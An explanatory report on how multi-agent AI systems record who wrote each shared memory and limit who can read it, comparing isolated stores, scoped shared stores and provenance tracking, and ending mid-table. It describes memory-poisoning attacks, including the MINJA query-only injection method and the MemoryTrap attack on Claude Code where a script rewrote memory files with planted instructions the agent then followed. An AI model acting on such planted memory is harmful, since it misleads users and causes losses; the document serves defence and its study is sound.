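# Recording which AI agent wrote each memory and limiting which agents can read it

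## How agents store memories, and why writers and readers matter

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model receives text and replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a database search or an email program. The software around the model carries out the request and returns the result. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only its context, the text it receives at each step, which does not outlast the session. According to *Using agent memory*, Anthropic's documentation for its hosted Claude agents, each session starts with a fresh context by default, and any state the agent built up is lost when the session ends.

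To carry information between sessions, an agent or the software around it saves a piece of text (a memory entry) in a place that survives the session (a memory store), and a later session retrieves it. When one assistant kept notes for one person, there was little reason to ask who wrote a note or who might read it, but companies now run many agents over one store. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent that updates a billing record and so changes another agent's schedule and a third agent's dashboard. The other two agents then act on text that they did not write and cannot easily check.

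### What persists between sessions

AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview from an industry foundation for agent software, sorts the several things people call "memory" by what they are good for. Files are the simplest kind. An agent writes notes into a directory and reads them later, and a human can open and correct the same files. Over time, old decisions, guesses and current guidance pile up in one document, and the reader can no longer tell them apart.

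A database searched by similarity of meaning suits larger collections. A separate model converts each entry into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. At search time, the same model converts the question, and the database returns the closest entries. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, sim(q, m) = q·m / (|q| |m|), which equals 1 when they point the same way. A question about late payment can return a note on overdue invoices even if the two share no words. The same search can miss an exact invoice number, so AAIF suggests adding keyword search for identifiers. Margalit and colleagues criticize plain similarity search because it selects entries by closeness alone, and the formula has no term for who is asking.

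When a history grows too long to send to the model at every step, software replaces the older part with a summary. This loses details, and AAIF notes that a mistaken conclusion can remain after its supporting material has left the context. Other systems extract single facts from conversations ("prefers email") or store people and things as a graph of dated relationships. AAIF distinguishes checkpoints from all of these because a checkpoint is meant to let an interrupted run resume, while a memory entry is meant to influence later work.

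### One entry from writing to reading

The example here is an invented firm that sells supplies to dental clinics. It runs three types of agent: a support agent that answers questions, a billing agent that sends invoices and chases payment, and a delivery agent that arranges shipments. Four instances of each type run at once, named support-1 to support-4 and so on, making twelve in total. All twelve keep notes on the same clinics.

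Suppose billing-3 reads an email in which a clinic, Harlow Dental, confirms that it pays after sixty days. The model produces a structured request to create a file, such as /memories/harlow-dental.txt, with the text "Pays at 60 days. No reminders before then." The model cannot access the disk itself. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a design for developers who host their own storage. In this design, the developer's application executes the request, and the path is only a prefix that the application maps onto real storage, such as a per-user directory or keys in a database. The developer therefore decides where to store the entry and what else to record with it.

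Margalit and colleagues, who built a shared memory service called MemClaw, write this operation as five values:

w = (a, c, s, t, p)

Here *a* is the agent that wrote the entry, *c* is the content, *s* is the scope (who may see the entry), *t* is its place in time and *p* is its provenance. For the Harlow note, *a* is billing-3, *c* is the sentence about sixty days, *s* might be "billing and support", *t* is the moment of writing, and *p* would point to the clinic's email. The model had to produce only *c*. Software fills in the other four values, so their accuracy depends on that software, and many stores leave some of them empty.

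Two days later, somebody at the clinic asks about an invoice, and support-2 opens a session. With Anthropic's memory tool, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the conversation) automatically includes an instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else. The model requests a listing, and the application returns file names and sizes. The model then requests harlow-dental.txt, and the application returns its text with line numbers. Other stores retrieve memories by search. In the architecture that Margalit and colleagues propose, the store first collects candidate memories by similarity, then drops those that the requesting agent may not see, works out which version is current, attaches the provenance, and returns a ranked list.

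The last step is insertion, which places the returned text in support-2's context next to the system prompt and the clinic's question. The model can then repeat the text to the clinic, act on it, or copy it into a new entry, so a read limit has to take effect before insertion. The software also determines whether the writer's name arrives with the text. ai-memory's *Agent identity (NHI)* ("NHI" stands for non-human identity) documents a default format that puts the writer's ID in the last column of every recalled entry. A plain text file doesn't include the writer's ID unless somebody adds it.

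### Which billing agent?

"The billing agent" refers to an agent type, which consists of a model, a set of instructions and some tools. Billing-3 is an instance of that type, one running copy with its own sequence of actions. A session is one continuous piece of work, such as a single support conversation. An instance may handle many sessions in a day, and a long session can pass to another instance if a process restarts. The user is the person the agent is helping, and the customer is the organisation that person belongs to. For example, Harlow Dental's receptionist and its owner are two users of one customer, and perhaps they should not see the same notes.

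Commercial products label memories in different ways, and their field names can mislead. AWS's agent memory service defines an "actor" as whoever interacts with the agent, whether a person, another agent or a system. Databricks' *Agent memory* requires each entry to have an actor ID, which identifies whoever the memory belongs to, and makes the session ID optional. In a support conversation the actor is usually the person from the clinic, so an investigator who assumes that field names the memory's author will be wrong. Mem0's *Entity-Scoped Memory* offers four tags, for user, agent, application and run. The agent tag holds a persona such as "meal_planner", which is a type of agent. None of the four tags is meant to identify the running copy, though a developer could use the run tag for that.

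The word "instance" also has two senses. Microsoft's Entra service issues identities to software agents, creating each one from a template for the agent's type, which Microsoft calls a blueprint. Microsoft recommends a unique identity for each "agent instance", but its planning guide tells developers that replicas of the same agent code don't need separate identities. The two pieces of advice are consistent if "agent instance" means a distinct agent, such as one department's audit agent, and "replicas" means copies that a system starts to handle more load. From here on, "instance" means a running copy.

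Suppose the dental supplier grows until it runs forty copies of its billing agent. The copies share a model, instructions and tools, but they have read different things. Only one of them opened an email with forged bank details for Harlow Dental, and it saved the new account number. If the entry's author is recorded as "billing agent", an investigator has to search forty histories to find what else the deceived copy wrote that afternoon.

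The same difficulty arises in law. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on liability for AI agents, discusses whether identical copies are one agent or many, and separates a "thin" problem of identity from a "thick" one. The thin problem is to connect each AI's actions to the humans best able to control them. This requires telling AIs apart, since otherwise one AI's actions may be attributed to another AI's human principal.

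Microsoft, by contrast, argues that giving each replica its own identity adds directory objects and overhead without improving audit, access control or accountability. This is persuasive for access control, since forty copies with the same rights need only one set of permissions. For accountability, at least for memory, the argument holds only if something else on each memory entry distinguishes the copies. A session or process ID can do this without adding directory objects. Anthropic's hosted service attributes every change in a store to the session that made it, which is normally enough to identify the copy because each session has its own context. Ai-memory's default IDs include the machine and process number, as in "ai:claude-code@workstation:pid-3812".

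### Claimed and authenticated writers

A writer's name on a memory is only as reliable as the method used to assign it. To identify the writer, ai-memory first uses any value the caller supplies on the command line or in the tool call. If the caller supplies none, it tries a configured setting, then the name the client program gave when it connected, and finally a label built from the machine and process. Support-2 could therefore store a note as billing-3, and because the model can fill in that field of the tool call, a hostile instruction in an email might be enough to make this happen. The developers call the identity "claimed, not attested", warn against basing security decisions on it alone, and planned cryptographic signatures for a later version. Their software does refuse to change a writer's ID once an entry is stored, but this also prevents a false ID from being corrected.

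An authenticated identity comes from the platform. In MemClaw, an agent can have its own credential. A gateway in front of the store looks up which agent the credential belongs to and replaces any agent ID in the request with that agent's ID. An intruder would need billing-3's credential to write as billing-3. MemClaw also issues keys for a whole customer organisation, which aren't tied to any particular agent.

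A platform can only authenticate agents separately if they have separate credentials. If the four billing instances share a key, the platform can verify only that one of them wrote a memory, and any copy number the agent adds is an unverified claim. Microsoft allows temporary identities that exist for a single task, but warns that creating them can take an unpredictable amount of time, and considers one identity per meeting or document impractical at high volume. Even when the platform can verify who wrote a memory, the content may be false, as it was when billing-3 recorded the forged account number.

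### Origin and permission are separate facts

That last case is why an entry needs provenance, the record of where it came from, as well as a writer's name. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of persistent state in agents, defines provenance as the source, timestamp and transformation that produced an item, and scope as which user, task, tool, time or group may use it. People often confuse the two because one label, such as "Harlow Dental", can look like both.

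A store can record who wrote each memory without limiting who can read it, or limit readers without recording writers. *Associate memory with users and select scoped reads*, from the graph database company Neo4j, describes a multi-tenant setting that requires a user identifier on certain writes but does not restrict all reads to that user. Conversely, if only four billing instances can open a directory of unsigned text files, other agents can't read the files, but nobody can tell which of the four wrote a given line. Mem0's tags also separate data better than they record authorship. Mem0 splits a write tagged with both a user and an agent into separate records, one for each tag, so a search for that agent's notes on that user returns an empty list.

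Three failures follow when scope or provenance is missing or wrong.

- An entry reaches the wrong reader, as when a support agent retrieves billing notes that Margalit and colleagues' example reserves for finance.
- A poisoned entry spreads: billing-3 saves the forged account number, and the other eleven instances read it and act on it, possibly long after the attacker has gone.
- Nobody can tell who wrote an entry, so nobody knows which instance to stop or which of its other notes to distrust.

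### Three views of what to do

One view is that each agent instance, agent type or customer should have its own memory store. An entry then cannot leak to or mislead agents that have no access to it, but agents have to rediscover what other agents already know.

A second approach is to keep one shared store and give every entry a scope that limits which agents can read it. The store checks this scope at each read. Agents can still use one another's work, but this is safe only if the check works on every route to the data.

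The third is to track what each memory was derived from, so that a summary stays linked to the notes and outside sources behind it. If one of those sources turns out to be hostile, the links identify every memory derived from it, including those written by trusted agents.

These views can be combined. Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, contrast a pool that all agents share with local memories that agents synchronise selectively, and observe that most real systems fall between the two. In the open-source platform that agentic-community documents, a research agent's note about Alice's favourite colour goes into a space that only Alice can see, while a budget finding is shared with her whole team. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a company-wide store that agents can read but not write to, and per-user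 stores that they can both read and write to. It also describes an audit log that records which agent and session each memory came from. The dental supplier could likewise give each of its twelve instances private working notes, keep one shared file per clinic with read rules, and link every summary to its sources.

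## The case for giving each agent its own store

If billing-3 keeps its notes where no other instance can open them, the forged account number for Harlow Dental stays with billing-3. Support-2 can't repeat it to the clinic, and billing-1 can't send a refund to that account. This holds however the model behaves, because the text never enters another instance's context.

The alternative to separate stores is to let the text in and rely on the model, or a filter in front of it, to catch anything malicious. Filters have a poor record here. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, asked GPT-4o to flag the malicious queries in their own attack. An instruction tailored to a medical agent caught 131 of 135 malicious queries on one medical dataset but none of 135 on a shopping agent. A general instruction to flag anything risky caught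 53 of the 135 shopping queries, but on the medical dataset it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. Newer models may well do better than GPT-4o, but a defender would have to test them again for every new kind of attack, whereas withholding read permission also stops attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes this argument in its security guidance for agents. *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* treats memory poisoning as a problem of lateral movement, the security term for an intruder's spread from one compromised system to others. If every agent reads from the same pool, one bad write becomes input to all of them. AWS lists five ways to divide memory (by session, user, tenant, agent and group, where a tenant is a customer organisation) and lets developers choose which ones matter for their work. It recommends allowing access across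 partitions only as an exception that somebody grants.

AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* grades a company's practice on five levels:

1. Agents, users and sessions share memory with no partitions, and nobody can tell contamination from normal operation.
2. The company divides memory by session or by user and sets basic permissions, but detection depends on people reading logs.
3. Structured paths divide the data automatically, and software checks writes against policy.
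4. The system verifies a cryptographic signature on every read, raises alarms on unusual access and quarantines suspect entries across agents.
5. Staff regularly simulate poisoning attacks to see whether the defences hold.

Partitioning comes early on this scale, and much of what follows deals with bad entries inside a partition. The guidance is a vendor's advice and includes no measurements. It is also less strict than "one store per agent". AWS objects to sharing by default, but accepts a common file of product knowledge that every support agent reads, provided somebody designed and authorised the sharing.

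### Four ways to divide a store

The weakest method is to keep all entries in one collection, label each in a metadata field, and have the software add a filter to every search. If a programmer leaves the filter out, the search covers everything. Mem0's *Partition Memories by Entity* shows this mistake at an imaginary travel service. A traveller named Cam tells a travel-planning agent about avoiding shellfish and liking boutique hotels. A chef agent then searches with only Cam's user ID, and the hotel preference comes back among the food notes. Mem0 calls this a leak and fixes it by filtering on the chef agent's label.

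The example also shows a drawback of isolation, perhaps unintentionally. After the fix, the chef agent's search for "Any food alerts?" returns only that Cam likes a style of Kyoto cuisine. The shellfish warning is in the travel planner's partition, which the chef agent no longer searches. The example is also hard to reconcile with Mem0's reference page, which says that a search by user alone skips any record with an agent, application or run tag. Anyone relying on such a filter therefore has reason to test what it returns.

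A namespace is a structured path, such as /billing/billing-3/. On its own it only labels memories, but it restricts access when the platform ties permissions to it. AWS does this, and its service blocks any retrieval outside the paths that an agent's role allows, even if the agent constructed the wrong path. A small error in the rule can still let an agent read too much. AWS's *Memory organization in AgentCore Memory* advises ending every path with a slash, because otherwise one customer's path can be the beginning of another's. In the dental firm, a rule that lets an agent read everything starting with /billing-1 would also let it read /billing-10 once the firm had that many copies.

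The third method is to give each partition its own database or file tree. A faulty query can't return rows from a database the agent isn't connected to. In Anthropic's hosted service, a developer can attach up to eight stores when a session starts but can't add more while it runs. Each store appears to the agent as a directory. The file system rejects writes to any store attached as read-only, so this limit doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

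Separate memory files limit an attack only if no single account can change them all. Cisco demonstrated this with an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which kept a separate memory file for each of a user's projects. A user asked the agent to set up an untrusted code repository and approved installing the packages it needed. An installation script then ran with the user's permissions, overwrote every project's memory files, and changed a global setting so that the attacker's text entered the context before each prompt. It also altered the user's shell configuration to turn automatic memory back on if the user had switched it off.

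The researchers planted a harmless instruction to begin each answer with a set phrase, and the agent followed it every time. They then planted bad security advice, and the agent recommended storing a secret key in a source file that the user would share with others. Idan Habler, one of the researchers, calls the vulnerability MemoryTrap in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*.

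Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt, where the model had treated them as high-authority instructions. This reduced the influence of a poisoned file, but scripts could still change the files. According to Cisco, Anthropic considers the user of the machine fully trusted, deliberately allows scripts running as that user to change memories, and holds users responsible for checking what they install. That position is defensible for a tool on one person's computer but would be a bad one for twelve company agents running under one account, since a script that deceived one of them could rewrite the notes of all twelve.

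The strongest method therefore gives each partition its own credentials and, ideally, its own encryption key. An intruder who steals billing-3's credential can open only billing-3's store. The encryption key also helps protect the data if somebody copies the underlying storage or a configuration error exposes it. AWS attaches a customer's key to a whole memory resource, so a firm that wants a different key for each partition needs several resources. AWS also suggests signing sensitive entries and checking the signature on each read. The check detects later tampering, but not an entry that was already false when billing-3 wrote it.

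Credentials also limit how finely a firm can divide its memory, however carefully the developer names the paths. Microsoft advises against giving replicas of an agent separate identities. A firm that follows this advice cannot enforce separate memory for each replica unless it uses another mechanism, such as attaching different stores to each session.

### What the products divide by

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* describes an isolated collection of memories for each scope. The developer chooses the labels that define a scope, such as an agent name and a user. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank API quickstart*, the service merges a new fact only with memories that have the same scope. It would therefore never merge a correction filed under "Harlow, billing agent" with a fact filed under "Harlow".

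Letta builds memory from blocks of text that stay in an agent's context. According to Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)*, creating an agent also creates the blocks defined for it and attaches them. Letta's *Shared memory* explains how to attach one block to several agents, which then see each other's changes immediately. A read-only setting applies to the whole block, so the dental firm couldn't let its billing agents edit a block that its support agents may only read.

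AWS used to offer three built-in variables for its paths: actor, session and memory strategy (the method the service uses to extract memories). Since August, developers have been able to define up to five more, such as one for a team or a customer organisation, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports flexible namespace variables* (2026).

| Product | What divides the memories | Where an agent type fits | What limits access |
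|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore Memory | Actor, session, strategy, up to five custom keys | A fixed part of the path or a custom key | Permissions tied to the path |
| Mem0 | User, agent, application, run | The agent tag | Filters in each search |
| Google Cloud Memory Bank | Any set of labels | A label such as agent name | Permissions tied to the labels |
| Anthropic Managed Agents | Separate stores | A store for that type | Which stores the developer attaches, and whether they are read-only |
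| Letta | Blocks attached to agents | A block attached to each agent of the type | Attachment, with read-only for a whole block |

Two other products organize memory around the user. Zep's *Migrate from Mem0* tells developers to create one Zep user, with its own graph of memories, for each user of the application, and one thread for each conversation. In Weaviate's *Scopes*, the outermost division is a project, which the service identifies from the caller's API key. This is safer than reading the project from a field in the request, because a confused or hostile agent can't claim to belong to another project.

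Most of these keys identify the person the agent is helping. They can stop Harlow's notes from reaching another clinic, but they don't separate billing-3 from billing-1 when both work on Harlow's account. None of the products in the table has a built-in key meant for one running copy of an agent. Letta comes closest by default, because each agent a developer creates can have its own blocks. A developer can also put the copy's name in a custom label or create a store for it.

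### How far one entry travels

The dental firm has three agent types with four instances each. Suppose billing-3 saves the forged account number, and every instance can read everything in the store it uses. If all the instances share one store, the entry can reach all 12. If each type has its own store, the entry can reach the 4 billing instances, and if each instance has its own, it reaches only billing-3.

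The true note that Harlow pays after sixty days has exactly the same reach: 12, 4 or 1. A partition doesn't know which entries are true. This is why the arithmetic alone can't settle how finely to divide a store. Let *r* be the number of instances that read an entry, *q* the chance that the entry is harmful, *b* the benefit of a good entry to each reader and *h* the harm of a bad one to each reader. The expected value of the entry is

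V = r × [(1 − q)b − qh]

The number of readers multiplies everything inside the brackets, so it changes the size of the result but not its sign. If a good note saves each reader one minute and a bad note wastes an hour of each reader's time, the expected savings and losses balance when q = 1/61, or about 1.6%. The firm should share notes with all twelve instances if q is below that rate and with none if it is above. Under these assumptions, a store for each type is never the best choice.

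Separate stores make sense once the readers differ. Delivery agents gain nothing from Harlow's payment terms, but a forged entry could still mislead them, so for them *b* is close to zero while *h* isn't. Harm may also grow faster than the number of readers. If eleven instances copy a false account number into their own notes, a twelfth may take the repetition for confirmation. Attackers also choose their targets, and one successful email to a common store reaches every agent, whereas separate stores require a success against each instance. That is harder, but maybe not much harder if the attacker can send the same email twelve times.

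Dividing by type lets agents that do the same job share what they learn, and it needs only three sets of permissions, but one deceived billing instance can still mislead the other three. Dividing by instance keeps the error within one instance, but it keeps useful notes there too. If the firm assigns cases to its four billing instances at random, then three times out of four the next question about Harlow's invoice goes to an instance that doesn't have the note about sixty days, and the clinic may get a reminder on day thirty. A fifth billing instance, started during a busy week, has no notes about any clinic. Each instance has to read the same emails and work out the same facts, and when billing-3 shuts down for good, somebody has to decide what happens to its notes.

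A firm can divide memory by both instance and type. Each instance has a private area that it can read and write, and each type has a common area that its instances can read. An instance's rough notes stay in its private area, and if somebody moves a note to the common area, all four instances of that type can read it.

No arrangement protects billing-3 from its own notes. Its next session will find the forged number there, and Anthropic warns that later sessions read such planted content "as trusted memory". A single instance with authority to issue refunds can lose a lot of money, even if the other eleven are unaffected.

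### How often poisoning works

Warnings about shared memory are most often based on MINJA (Memory Injection Attack), an experiment by Dong and colleagues. Earlier attacks relied on an intruder being able to write directly to the store. In MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask the agent questions and see its answers, and who tries to corrupt the answers another user will get.

The attack exploits agents that save past questions with the reasoning used to answer them, then retrieve similar ones as examples for new questions. The attacker asks a normal question about a victim, such as a patient, and adds text that leads the agent to reason about a different patient. The agent saves the question with the misdirected reasoning. The attacker then asks again several times, removing more of the added text each time, while the earlier records lead the agent to repeat the same reasoning.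 Eventually the store contains an innocent-looking question with wrong reasoning, which the agent retrieves when another user asks about the victim.

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on agents for medical records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions, with nine pairs of victim and substitute in each setting. They mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 harmless ones. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries led the agent to produce the intended false reasoning, and the planted records later corrupted 76.8% of its answers to test questions about the victim. The second rate ranged from 57% when the target was a patient's identity to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o.

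Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argued in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that these conditions favoured the attacker, since a working hospital system would already contain many correct records. When they repeated the attack on a medical agent with an empty store, it succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Success fell to about 7% and 0% after they added six legitimate records, two of them about the victim. It rose again, to 38% and 27%, when the agent retrieved ten records per question instead of three and so picked up more of the planted ones.

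The drop is large, but the study is narrow. It used one victim, one substitute and two small models. Its main comparison planted only two poisoned queries, where Dong and colleagues used fifteen in their medical tests. It also retrieved records by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one question into another, which favours correct records over those that mention a second patient's number. Dong and colleagues had also varied the number of harmless queries, although theirs did not concern the victim. As that number rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% for patient identities, but stayed near 89% for medication and 98% for shopping. Correct records therefore seem to protect well in some settings and hardly at all in others. Sunil and colleagues expect a hospital with millions of records to be much safer. That is plausible for patients with long histories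 but doubtful for a new patient with no records.

The critique implies a drawback to isolation. If correct records on the same subject dilute a planted one, splitting a store leaves each part with fewer correct records to dilute it. A new instance with an empty store is close to the condition in which the attack worked best. Neither group tested this, but splitting a store may well raise each agent's chance of being deceived while lowering the number deceived, since a planted record would reach fewer readers.

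MINJA also shows that it matters how memory is divided. The attack passes from one user to another through memory they share. If support-2 speaks to a dishonest caller in the morning and to Harlow's receptionist in the afternoon, a store for each instance doesn't protect Harlow, because both conversations feed support-2's store. A store for each clinic would stop the attack. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could get around such a division by taking over an account. That is true, although they did not test it, but the division still makes the attack harder. Any user could carry it out before, whereas now an attacker would need a stolen account, and each one would give access to only one partition.

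### Private notes first, shared notes after review

The usual way to reduce the drawbacks of isolation is to make it temporary. Each instance writes its notes to a private area. A reviewer checks them and copies the sound ones to a common store, which all instances can read but none can change, and the rest expire. The other instances would get Billing-3's note about sixty days a day late, but they would never see the forged account number if the reviewer caught it.

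Current products have the parts for this. Anthropic's service allows this mix of read-only and writable stores, and developers can build the review step with its API. A background process can also consolidate notes into a new store without altering the original, so someone can compare the two before switching the agents to the new one. Google Cloud can delete memories after a set time and keeps earlier revisions for inspection.

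In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Habler argues that agents that share memories "transfer trust rather than just data", and he recommends a check when data passes from one agent to another. Cisco's own demonstration covered only one user's projects and sessions, so his warning about spread between users applies to other designs. His recommendation still fits promotion well, because promotion creates a single point at which to check.

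If each of the twelve instances writes twenty notes a day, someone has to check 240, most of them routine. Automated review is the obvious remedy, and Sunil and colleagues tried a system that gave each proposed memory a trust score between 0 and 1 and stored only those that scored well. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it rejected all 23 proposed entries, so the store stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, including 54 poisoned entries that all received the maximum score.

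These are small models from 2024 and early 2025, and a stronger judge would probably catch more. But the forged account number looks like any other, so no model could tell from the sentence alone that a thief supplied it. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking a proposed change against a trusted database that agents cannot alter. The dental firm could likewise check a new account number against the bank details it already holds, and call the clinic if they differ.

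## The case for a shared store with rules on who may read

Suppose Harlow Dental reports that a crate of gloves never arrived. Support-1 takes the call, delivery-2 finds that the courier returned the crate to the warehouse, and billing-4 is about to send a reminder for the full invoice. Within the hour, each agent needs to know what the others found. If the agents kept private notes in separate stores, a daily review of those notes would come too late to stop the reminder.

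With a shared store and read rules, delivery-2 writes its note once, and each entry can have different readers. The rules can let billing agents see that the crate came back and keep delivery agents from seeing Harlow's payment terms.

The larger advantage of a shared store appears when permissions change. Software checks the current permissions at each read, so one change applies to every entry it concerns, including those written months ago. With separate stores, a firm can change access by detaching a store from some agents and attaching it to others, but this grants or removes access to everything in the store at once. Any copies that agents made in their own stores also remain there.

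### How Collaborative Memory decides a read

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a rule. Its design starts from two permission graphs. One links users to the agents they may use, and the other links agents to the resources they may open, such as databases and tools. A(u, t) is the set of agents that user *u* may use at time *t*, and R(a, t) is the set of resources that agent *a* may open at that time. An administrator grants or withdraws a permission by adding or deleting a link.

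When an agent finishes a piece of work, software turns the exchange into short entries. It attaches provenance that nobody can change afterwards: the time, the user who contributed the entry, the agents that produced it, A(m), and the resources they opened while doing so, R(m). Agent *a*, working for user *u* at time *t*, may then read the entries

M(u, a, t) = { m : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t) }

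where ⊆ means "is contained in". The user must have permission to use every agent that helped to write the entry, and the reading agent must have access to every resource behind it.

Suppose an accounts clerk uses a billing agent, which reads the firm's accounts mailbox and records that Harlow pays after sixty days. Then A(m) = {billing} and R(m) = {accounts mailbox}. A colleague in customer service asks a support agent about Harlow. The colleague meets the first condition because they are allowed to use both billing and support agents, but the support agent gets the note only if it is allowed to open the mailbox. If it isn't, the colleague can still learn this by asking a billing agent. A warehouse manager who is allowed to use only delivery agents fails the first condition and can't get the note.

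The entries are also split into two tiers, one private to each user and one shared among users. The formula doesn't consider which user an entry came from, so keeping private entries private depends on the tiers. In most of the experiments, an agent received the entries most similar to the question, up to ten from its current user's private tier and up to ten from the shared tier that satisfied the rule. Rezazadeh and colleagues don't make clear whether private entries must also satisfy the rule, which would matter when a user loses the right to use an agent.

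A write policy determines what enters each tier and in what form. In the experiments, GPT-4o wrote the private entries under an instruction to keep whatever would help that user. For the shared tier, it was told to extract generally applicable knowledge and remove anything specific to the user. This second instruction suits facts from the news better than notes on customers. If the user is Harlow's receptionist, the model might remove the clinic's name and leave billing-1 with a note that some customer pays late. A model may also fail to remove something sensitive, and the researchers concede that occasional policy breaches remain possible. A read policy can redact entries again when an agent retrieves them, but in the experiments it returned permitted entries word for word.

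### What sharing saved in the experiments

In their first experiment, Rezazadeh and colleagues measured the benefit of sharing memory. They divided 609 news articles into six collections by subject and gave each collection to one specialist agent. Five users asked questions that required facts from several articles, and the researchers varied the share of questions that users had in common. Compared with separate memories, sharing memory cut searches of the collections by up to 61% when half the questions were common and by 59% when three quarters were. Accuracy averaged above 90% with sharing and was similar or slightly lower without it. All five users could use all six agents, so the experiment didn't test any restriction on reading.

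In the second experiment, users had unequal permissions. A market researcher could use one agent, a financial analyst and a logistics lead two each, and a strategy director all four. Sharing again reduced the number of calls to resources. But GPT-4o had invented the 200 business tasks and simulated the databases and forecasting tools. There were no correct answers to compare the results with, so it is not known whether the answers got better or worse.

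The third experiment changed permissions over time. Five users asked five agents the same 100 science questions at each of nine stages, while the store kept accumulating entries. The number of links between users and agents grew from 5 to all 25, then shrank back to 5. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and collections that their current links allowed.

This is weaker support for the read rule than it looks. By the time the researchers began removing links, the store probably contained material on most of the questions, so steady accuracy would have suggested a leak. But accuracy could fall even if the rule were broken, because a user with no link to the right agent may get no answer whatever the store contains. The researchers also never took a collection away from an agent, so they didn't test whether the second half of the rule, R(m) ⊆ R(a, t), holds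 after such a change.

### Restrictions that pass to derived entries

That second half works only if R(m) is complete. If an agent writes a summary from older entries without opening any database, the software may record no resources for it. Every agent then passes this part of the check, because the empty set is contained in every set. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by passing an entry's restrictions on to any entries that agents derive from it.

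Each MAP-Graph entry has an identifier, its text, an owner agent, a visibility setting, references to its parents (the sources and entries it came from), an optional trust label and other metadata. When an agent writes from earlier entries, the new entry's scope, meaning the set of agents that may read it, is the intersection of its parents' scopes. If billing and support may read one parent, and billing and delivery may read the other, only billing may read the new entry. If the parents have no reader in common, only the agent that wrote the new entry may read it. If none of the parents has a scope, every agent on the task may read it, so leaving a source without a scope is risky.

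A search first excludes every entry the requesting agent may not read. It then scores each remaining entry by multiplying its similarity to the question by a trust value between 0 and 1, and returns the five entries with the highest scores. Because permission isn't part of the score, even a very close match can't make up for a missing permission.

A memory's trust value depends on all of its ancestors. A private ancestor multiplies it by 0.45, an untrusted or poisoned one by 0.25, and a revoked one by 0.15, and these penalties compound. A summary that would otherwise have a trust value of 0.8 falls to 0.36 if it has a private ancestor, to 0.12 if it has a revoked one, and to 0.054 if it has both.

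A second check, or gate, applies when an agent proposes to act. Entries that support an answer need a trust score of at least 0.30. The minimum is 0.60 for an ordinary action and 0.85 for a high-risk one. An entry with a score of 0.7 can therefore support a reply to a clinic but not a refund, if the firm classes refunds as high-risk. The gate also blocks any high-risk action that relies on an entry with a private, untrusted or revoked ancestor, whatever the entry's score.

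When somebody revokes a source, the software clears the source's list of readers and immediately updates the entries that refer to it directly. Entries that refer to it indirectly lose trust the next time the software evaluates them. The software deletes nothing, so an investigator can still follow the links. But the permission check covers only an entry's own scope and its direct sources, so a summary of a summary of the revoked source may still reach an agent's context, though with a low ranking. The gate can then stop the agent from acting on the text, but not from reading it.

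Wang and colleagues tested this on 2,700 synthetic tasks in corporate work, software engineering and research. Four agents worked on each task in turn, and the system then had to allow the proposed action, block it, redact something or ask for further checks. All the methods used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

| Method | Tasks handled safely and usefully | Forbidden reads that succeeded | Actions allowed after revocation |
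|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 65.5% | No attempts | 39.8% |
| One open pool | 67.3% | 100% | 47.6% |
| A separate store for each agent | 69.2% | No attempts | 40.0% |
| Simplified Collaborative Memory | 69.1% | 43.1% | 39.8% |
| MAP-Graph | 95.0% | 0% | 0% |
| MAP-Graph without the gate | 69.4% | 0% | 35.1% |
| MAP-Graph without the permission filter | 96.0% | 100% | 0% |

Agents with no memory went ahead after revocation as often as agents with the simplified Collaborative Memory. Many of these failures therefore had little to do with what the store returned. The model approved actions it should have refused, and neither method had a gate to block them. MAP-Graph lost most of its lead when the researchers removed its gate.

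The permission filter lowered the success rate by about one percentage point, because the forbidden entries were useful. Without the filter, every attempted forbidden read succeeded, though the gate still prevented nearly all harmful actions. A firm that monitored only its agents' actions would miss those reads.

The first column of results is also scored leniently, since any cautious response counts as a success when the right decision was something other than "allow". MAP-Graph chose the exact decision 72.7% of the time. It allowed an action it should have stopped in 41 cases, all in the tasks about risky actions. The tasks came with correct labels for owner, visibility, trust and revocation, which real emails don't have. Memory started empty for every task, so the study didn't test what happens to notes that are months old. Each method ran only once. On a subset of 540 tasks, the filter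 stopped all 1,334 attempted forbidden reads with each of three small models, which is good evidence that the code works as designed when the labels are right.

### An agent loses access at 14:00

Suppose the dental firm's support agents may read the accounts mailbox until 14:00, when an administrator withdraws the permission. By then support-2 has done three things:

- At 10:00 it read the mailbox and wrote entry 1, which records that Harlow pays after sixty days.
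- At 11:00 it retrieved entry 2, in which billing-3 had noted, from the same mailbox, that Harlow disputes an invoice.
- At 13:00 it wrote entry 3, a summary of Harlow's account, from entries 1 and 2 and without opening the mailbox again.

If support-2 had its own store, entries 1 and 3 would stay there, along with any copy it had made of entry 2. Under the two shared designs, the next read after 14:00 has a different result.

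| Entry | Under the rule of Rezazadeh and colleagues | If the firm revokes the mailbox under the design of Wang and colleagues |
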